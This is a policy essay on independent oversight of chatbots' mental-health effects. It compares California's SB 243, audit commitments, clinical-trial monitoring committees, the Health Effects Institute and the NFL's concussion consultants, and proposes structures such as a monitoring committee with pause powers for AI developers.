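California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs, a definition that may include some general-purpose chatbots. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that include the number of crisis referrals they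 made.

The law as Newsom signed it doesn't require an outside evaluator to test the chatbot. As in the Raine case, a count of referrals doesn't show whether they helped anyone. Clinicians can criticise the public protocol, but they need tests to find out whether the chatbot follows it.

The European Union goes further on access. Under its code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" should let external evaluators test those models free of charge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This helps evaluators who can't afford access, but they may not test conversations with distressed users, because a model can pose a systemic risk in many other ways.

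In the United States, officials are relying partly on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the standards will be.

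A commitment to hire an auditor doesn't guarantee that the audit will cover mental health. The auditor could check a company's security and internal controls thoroughly without consulting a psychiatrist or reading any conversations with suicidal users. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. To cover mental health, the auditors' instructions would have to name suicide, delusions and emotional dependence, and give clinicians enough access to test for them.

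## Arrangements that protect paid experts from the payer

An auditor hired by an AI developer still depends on the developer for payment. Some other industries have paid for expert judgement for decades under rules that limit the payer's control. Drug companies pay outside committees to monitor clinical trials. Vehicle makers share the cost of an institute that studies air pollution, and the National Football League (NFL) helps pay for independent doctors at American football games. Chatbot developers could learn from the failures of all three arrangements.

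### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside experts who examine the results of a clinical trial while it is running. The trial's sponsor, the company that runs it, usually appoints and pays them. In many trials the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the new drug, but the committee can find out. It discusses matters such as recruitment with the sponsor in an open session. In a closed session, attended only by the committee and an independent statistician, it compares deaths and side effects between patients who get the new drug and those who don't.

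According to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), committee members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors apart from their fee. A written charter, ideally agreed before the first patient joins, sets out what they will see and what they can recommend. They can advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. FDA had not put the draft into effect by July 2026, and US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent.

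A sponsor that ignores its committee takes a serious risk, though, partly because the FDA may read the committee's advice. The agency recommends that sponsors report every safety recommendation to it, and it can ask for the committee's records after the trial.

Committees also need a rule for when to stop a trial. If a committee checks the results five times and stops whenever the p-value is below 0.05, it has about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake when the drug has no effect, because each check is another chance for a fluke. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock published a stricter rule. With five checks, the committee stops only if the p-value is below about 0.016, which brings the overall risk back to 5%. Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

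The committee uses judgment in applying these rules. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, gives the example of a drug that has passed the threshold for benefit but has also shown an unexpected danger. The committee may let the trial continue to find out whether the benefit outweighs the danger.

In 2006 a committee ended one of Pfizer's most promising projects in about a day. Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol, in 15,067 patients. On 1 December the committee counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug and 51 in a group of about the same size taking the older drug alone, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, a gap that wide would appear in a single check less than 1% of the time.

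The committee told Pfizer early the next morning, and the FDA learned that afternoon, according to the cardiology magazine DAIC (2006). Pfizer stopped the trial, which was due to run until 2009. It also ended every other torcetrapib trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

Merck tested its painkiller Vioxx in trials related to Alzheimer's disease without a monitoring committee. Researchers who later studied the results thought a committee would have stopped one trial early because of the deaths, according to Medical Xpress (2008). Merck's own investigators could see who was taking the drug but did not identify a safety problem.

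Another Vioxx trial did have a committee, but its chair had what Ellenberg calls "nontrivial financial relationships" with Merck. After the committee's last formal meeting, while some patients were still taking the drugs, the chair signed a contract to advise Merck for up to $60,000 over two years. The chair resented any suggestion of a conflict and said the committee had finished its task. Even so, a member who expects such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The CTTI, which works to improve clinical trials, says members should report new ties at every meeting and may have to resign over them. A ban on working for the sponsor for a few years afterwards would also cover later offers.

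Public funders can also pressure these committees, and some members depend on government grants for their own research. Ellenberg writes that in a large trial of women's health, the US government's heart institute refused to let the committee discuss its recommendations without institute staff present, and at times pressed it on what to recommend. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions.

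Nobody knows how often committees miss a danger, because these cases became known through unusual events. Only one of the 22 committee members interviewed for *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* had received specific training, and many described recruitment as somewhat exclusive.

### A monitoring committee for a chatbot

A developer could set up a similar committee of perhaps seven people, including psychiatrists, a suicide researcher, a statistician and someone who has been through a crisis. The developer should not choose the members itself. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how four drug companies shared one committee to oversee studies of drugs already in use, and paid its members through an intermediary. The companies had trouble finding experts who were independent of all four, and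 concluded that they could have left the search to the intermediary or a professional body.

An analyst outside the product team would give the committee weekly figures on conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence, broken down by user age and model version. The committee would also see complaints, reports of deaths and a sample of conversations with personal details removed. If the developer first released a new version to only some users, the committee could compare those users with the rest.

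Unlike a drug company, the developer would have to see the same figures as the committee, because its engineers need them to repair the model. The committee's independence would depend instead on controlling what counts as an incident. If the developer made its detection software less sensitive, the number of recorded incidents would fall without anyone being safer. Such a committee would probably fail in this way, so it should approve any changes to the definitions and read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag.

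It would also have to work faster than most trial committees. NPR estimates that roughly 1.35 million people a week show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a new version gave harmful answers to an extra 0.1% of them, about 1,350 more people would be affected each week. If the committee met monthly, more than 5,000 people could receive harmful answers before it acted. The charter should let the chair act within a day when the figures cross an agreed limit.

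Because no regulator approves general chatbots, the committee would need more formal power than similar committees in medicine. It could be able to require the company to return users to the previous version for up to 14 days. The company's board would then have to end or extend that rollback and give its reasons in writing.

Seven members working three days a month at $3,000 a day would cost $756,000 a year, plus the cost of the analysts. False alarms would probably cost the developer much more. During a pause, people would still have the previous version, and the pause would end after two weeks unless the board extended it. The developer's executives might object that a few outsiders, alarmed by a handful of transcripts, could take away something that helps millions of people, but Pfizer gave up a potential blockbuster drug on its committee's advice. The objection is stronger if the previous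 version is more dangerous than the new one, and in that case the committee should leave the new version in place and ask the developer to fix it.

Members would also want protection from lawsuits. Ellenberg notes that drug companies often agree to cover their committee members' legal costs, but a company's own lawyer has a duty to defend the company first. Ellenberg would prefer that members buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fee, though insurers know too little about the risk to price it easily.

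### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of vehicles and engines fund it in roughly equal shares. The agency and the manufacturers often disagree about how strict pollution rules should be, so each has reason to watch for bias towards the other.

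Nobody who works for a sponsor sits on the institute's board. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had dismissed during the Watergate scandal. One committee of scientists chooses the research projects, and another, which has no part in choosing or supervising them, criticises the final reports. The institute publishes each report with the criticism, whatever the result, and takes no position on what the rules should be.

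Its best-known work checked another group's study. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published a study of 8,111 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry critics demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

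Harvard turned to the institute, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the records in confidence, checked a sample against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the calculations and then tried other methods of analysis. In 2000 it reported results close to the original ones for both studies. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and that another pollutant, sulphur dioxide, was associated with deaths in the larger study. The team would have had little reason to look for these complications if it had only wanted to defend Harvard.

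In 2002, researchers on a large study the institute had funded discovered that the default settings in their statistical software had led them to overestimate the effect of particle pollution on daily deaths. Their corrected estimate was about half the original. The institute published the new analyses the following year, even though they made pollution look less dangerous.

Its work is also slow. The check on the Harvard study came out three years after the EPA set its limits, and some members of Congress kept demanding the raw data for more than a decade. An independent check can make a finding more credible without persuading people to accept a rule that costs them money.

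BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen also funded their own European research group, but no government paid half its budget. Like the tobacco companies' research council, the group had no sponsor with an interest in finding harm. In 2014 it paid for an experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen rigged to cheat on emissions tests.

### A pooled fund for research on chatbots

Several AI developers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their number of users, and a government or a group of foundations could match the money. At two cents per weekly user, a company with a billion weekly users would pay $20 million a year. An independent board would choose the projects, and a separate committee would review the results.

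That would pay for much larger studies than OpenAI's grants of up to $100,000. The median project grant from the National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, according to an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press by researchers in AI and developmental psychology. The levy could fund about 31 grants of that size each year, whereas OpenAI's whole $2 million programme would cover three.

Foundations have already built something like the other half of this fund. Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations including the Ford Foundation, has pledged $500 million to work on AI and society. An outside organisation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, manages a pooled fund for them and hires the staff who oversee the grants, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution*. Humanity AI covers much more than mental health, but it shows that funders who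 want to share control can find an outside manager for the money.

Some developers already pay for outside research. Anthropic, for example, has a $5 million programme on users' wellbeing. Grantees get technical help and access to the company's models, and Anthropic says they will work fully independently and publish their tests for any developer to use. These are good terms for building tests, but long-term research on loneliness also needs records of users' conversations.

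Privacy is the best argument against sharing those records, because many users have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Harvard faced a milder version of this problem and solved it by giving its records to one trusted team under a confidentiality agreement. Approved researchers could study chatbot records on the developer's computers, with names removed, and take away only the results. Some people would still be recognisable from their stories, so users should be able to refuse.

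A fund like this could easily end up paying for good studies of harmless questions, because each developer could withhold the records needed to study the awkward ones. Developers should therefore promise data as well as money for at least five years, and any developer that refuses a data request should lose the right to advertise its membership.

### Academics who set their own agenda

The AI Psychological Research Coalition is trying to choose research questions without AI developers. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition, which held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026. Chatterjee (2026), in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, describes a gathering of psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. The organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats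 Weekly* (2026).

The coalition agreed on seven subjects that urgently need research. The list starts with mental illness, including crises and deaths, and also covers relationships, children's development and "addictive-like" use. Developers have less reason to fund work on dependence than on suicide, so a list they didn't write is useful. The coalition also plans shared research facilities and an evidence review that it will keep up to date.

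None of the coalition's named supporters is an AI developer. When it launched in February, apparently under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, Fairplay listed the supporters as the University of North Carolina and its psychologist Mitch Prinstein, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and Fairplay itself. The announcement did not include how much money anyone had given. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, was a partner in the October conference.

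Several of these supporters want stricter laws, so they have an interest in alarming results. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which has sued OpenAI, sent representatives to the conference and could use such results in court. According to SmarterArticles, the coalition candidly calls its own review of the evidence "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". The coalition should publish who pays for what, with amounts, and let someone outside the campaign groups choose which studies get support. Otherwise developers will be able to dismiss its findings on the same grounds that its members might use to dismiss developers' research.

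Because the coalition is independent of developers, it also lacks access to their records. It asks for anonymous accounts from adults who have noticed significant changes in themselves or someone they know after prolonged use of AI. These accounts can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to measure, but they can't show how common those harms are.

### The doctors at American football games

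The NFL's first experts on concussion worked under the league's control. In 1994 its commissioner set up a committee on mild brain injury. The chair, Elliot Pellman, was a rheumatologist and a team doctor for the New York Jets, and several other members also worked for teams. From 2003 the committee published a series of papers that found no evidence of lasting harm from repeated concussions. One paper suggested that some concussed players could safely return to the same game.

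The New York Times reported in 2016 that the NFL's concussion committee had left more than 100 diagnosed concussions out of its figures, which made concussions look less common. The league replied that the committee had never claimed its papers included every concussion. By then the league had replaced the committee, whose last two chairmen resigned in 2009 after years of criticism from other scientists.

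In 2013 the league and the players' union introduced unaffiliated neurotrauma consultants, doctors with experience of head injuries who do not work for any team. The league and the union choose and pay them jointly. Each team has one on its sideline, and another watches video of the game from a booth. They help examine any player who may have a concussion, but the team's own doctor makes the final decision on whether the player returns.

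On 25 September 2022 Tua Tagovailoa, the Miami Dolphins' quarterback, hit his head on the ground, got up and stumbled. The rules allowed a player who stumbled to return if the doctors decided the cause was not neurological. The team doctor and the consultant attributed the stumble to an earlier back injury, and Tagovailoa played the second half. Four days later he hit his head again in another game. His fingers stiffened in a way that can follow a brain injury, and medical staff took him off on a stretcher.

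The union used its right to dismiss the consultant before the investigation was over. The league and the union then jointly concluded that the doctors had followed the rules but that the outcome was not what the rules were meant to produce. The doctors had relied on an earlier examination of Tagovailoa's back instead of examining it during the concussion check. Within two weeks of the first game, the two sides changed the rules so that a player who shows ataxia (poor balance, coordination or speech caused by a neurological problem) can no longer return to play that day.

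The next day, the new rule kept out a player who had passed his concussion examination. A spotter in the booth thought that Teddy Bridgewater, Tagovailoa's replacement, had stumbled, so Bridgewater could not return to the game. The rule also didn't protect players when nobody noticed a problem. On Christmas Day Tagovailoa hit his head again and kept playing, and doctors didn't diagnose a concussion until the day after.

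### A jointly appointed clinician

A developer could employ a psychiatrist jointly with an outside body. The psychiatrist would attend the meetings where the company decides on a release, see all the mental-health test results and sign a statement of agreement or objection. This would require one senior salary and some delay, far less than the monitoring committee would.

Chatbot users have no union, so the second employer is hard to find. A suicide-prevention charity or a public health office could serve as that employer if it took no money from the developer and could refuse the company's candidate. The American Psychological Association has the expertise, but its partnership with OpenAI would make it a weaker choice at that company.

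The 2022 case suggests that an outside clinician may simply come to agree with the insiders. The consultant and the team doctor had different employers but shared a mistaken explanation. A psychiatrist who works with a developer's engineers every day will hear many plausible reasons why a bad test result doesn't matter.

The NFL responded by removing some of the doctors' discretion, and an AI developer could do the same with a short list of test results that automatically stop a release. The list might include a new model giving a suicidal teenager instructions for self-harm in any test conversation, or scoring worse than its predecessor on suicide-related tests by more than chance would explain. The company could then release the model only after fixing the fault and repeating the test.

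Engineers could fairly complain about such a list, because some alarms will be false and a good model will sometimes wait for nothing, as Bridgewater did. But they would know the list in advance and could run the same tests months before the planned release. The list should be short enough that the company doesn't start looking for exceptions.

In football, the union probably had good reason to dismiss the consultant quickly, but a consultant whom either side can fire may learn to avoid annoying either one. The psychiatrist should lose the job only if both employers agree or an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct.

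### Protections inside a company

A developer could strengthen its existing advisory council or protect its own clinicians without creating a new institution.

Members of a council could serve a single three-year term, because a renewable term would give them a reason to please the company as its end approached. The company could remove a member only for a stated cause, such as leaking users' data, and an outside arbitrator would decide whether the cause was real. Employees could have similar protection for a year after raising a safety concern.

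The company would answer formal advice in writing within, say, 30 days. If the members disagreed with the answer, they could take the matter to the board of directors without asking the product team. Reading a warning would make some directors more careful, because they would find it harder to claim that nobody told them.

Members could publish a dissent as long as it contained no personal data or confidential product details. If the company had not yet announced a product, they might have to wait until it did. Under this rule, OpenAI's council could have published its objection to adult mode straight after the January briefing, because Sam Altman had announced the plan in October. A company might respond to the rule by briefing its advisers later or telling them less, so members also need a right to information.

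A company can still abolish the council, as Twitter did by email. The FDA asks drug companies to set out in a committee's charter how they would disband it and explain the decision to the agency. An AI developer could promise 90 days' notice and a final public report by the members. It could also put this promise in a contract with an outside body, since a new owner could ignore a web page much more easily.

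### How the options compare

The table includes OpenAI's current council as a baseline. It also includes evaluators such as Transluce, which test models under contract with the developer. The ratings are judgements made on the assumption that the developer keeps its promises.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present advisory council | Low to medium; the company chooses the members | Briefings | Days to months | None beyond advice |
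| Council with internal protections | Medium | Briefings, with a right to ask for more | About a month for an answer | Can go to the board and publish a dissent |
| Clinical monitoring committee | Medium to high, if an outside body appoints it | Incident figures and sample conversations | A day to a week | Can require a short pause |
| Pooled research fund | High | Records, if the companies keep their promise | Years | None, except through publication |
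| Jointly appointed clinician | Medium | Test results and release meetings | Days | Can object; some results stop a release automatically |
| Outside evaluator | Medium to high | Models, sometimes before release | Weeks to months | None, except through publication |
| Academics' coalition | High towards developers, less so towards campaigners | Public models and volunteers' stories | Months to years | None, except through publication |

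A pooled fund, the slowest of these arrangements, could make the fastest, a monitoring committee, more independent. If the fund's board also appointed and paid the committee, no developer would choose the people who could pause its product. The committee could refer to the fund any questions it had no time to study, such as whether users who talk to a chatbot every night for a year see less of their friends.
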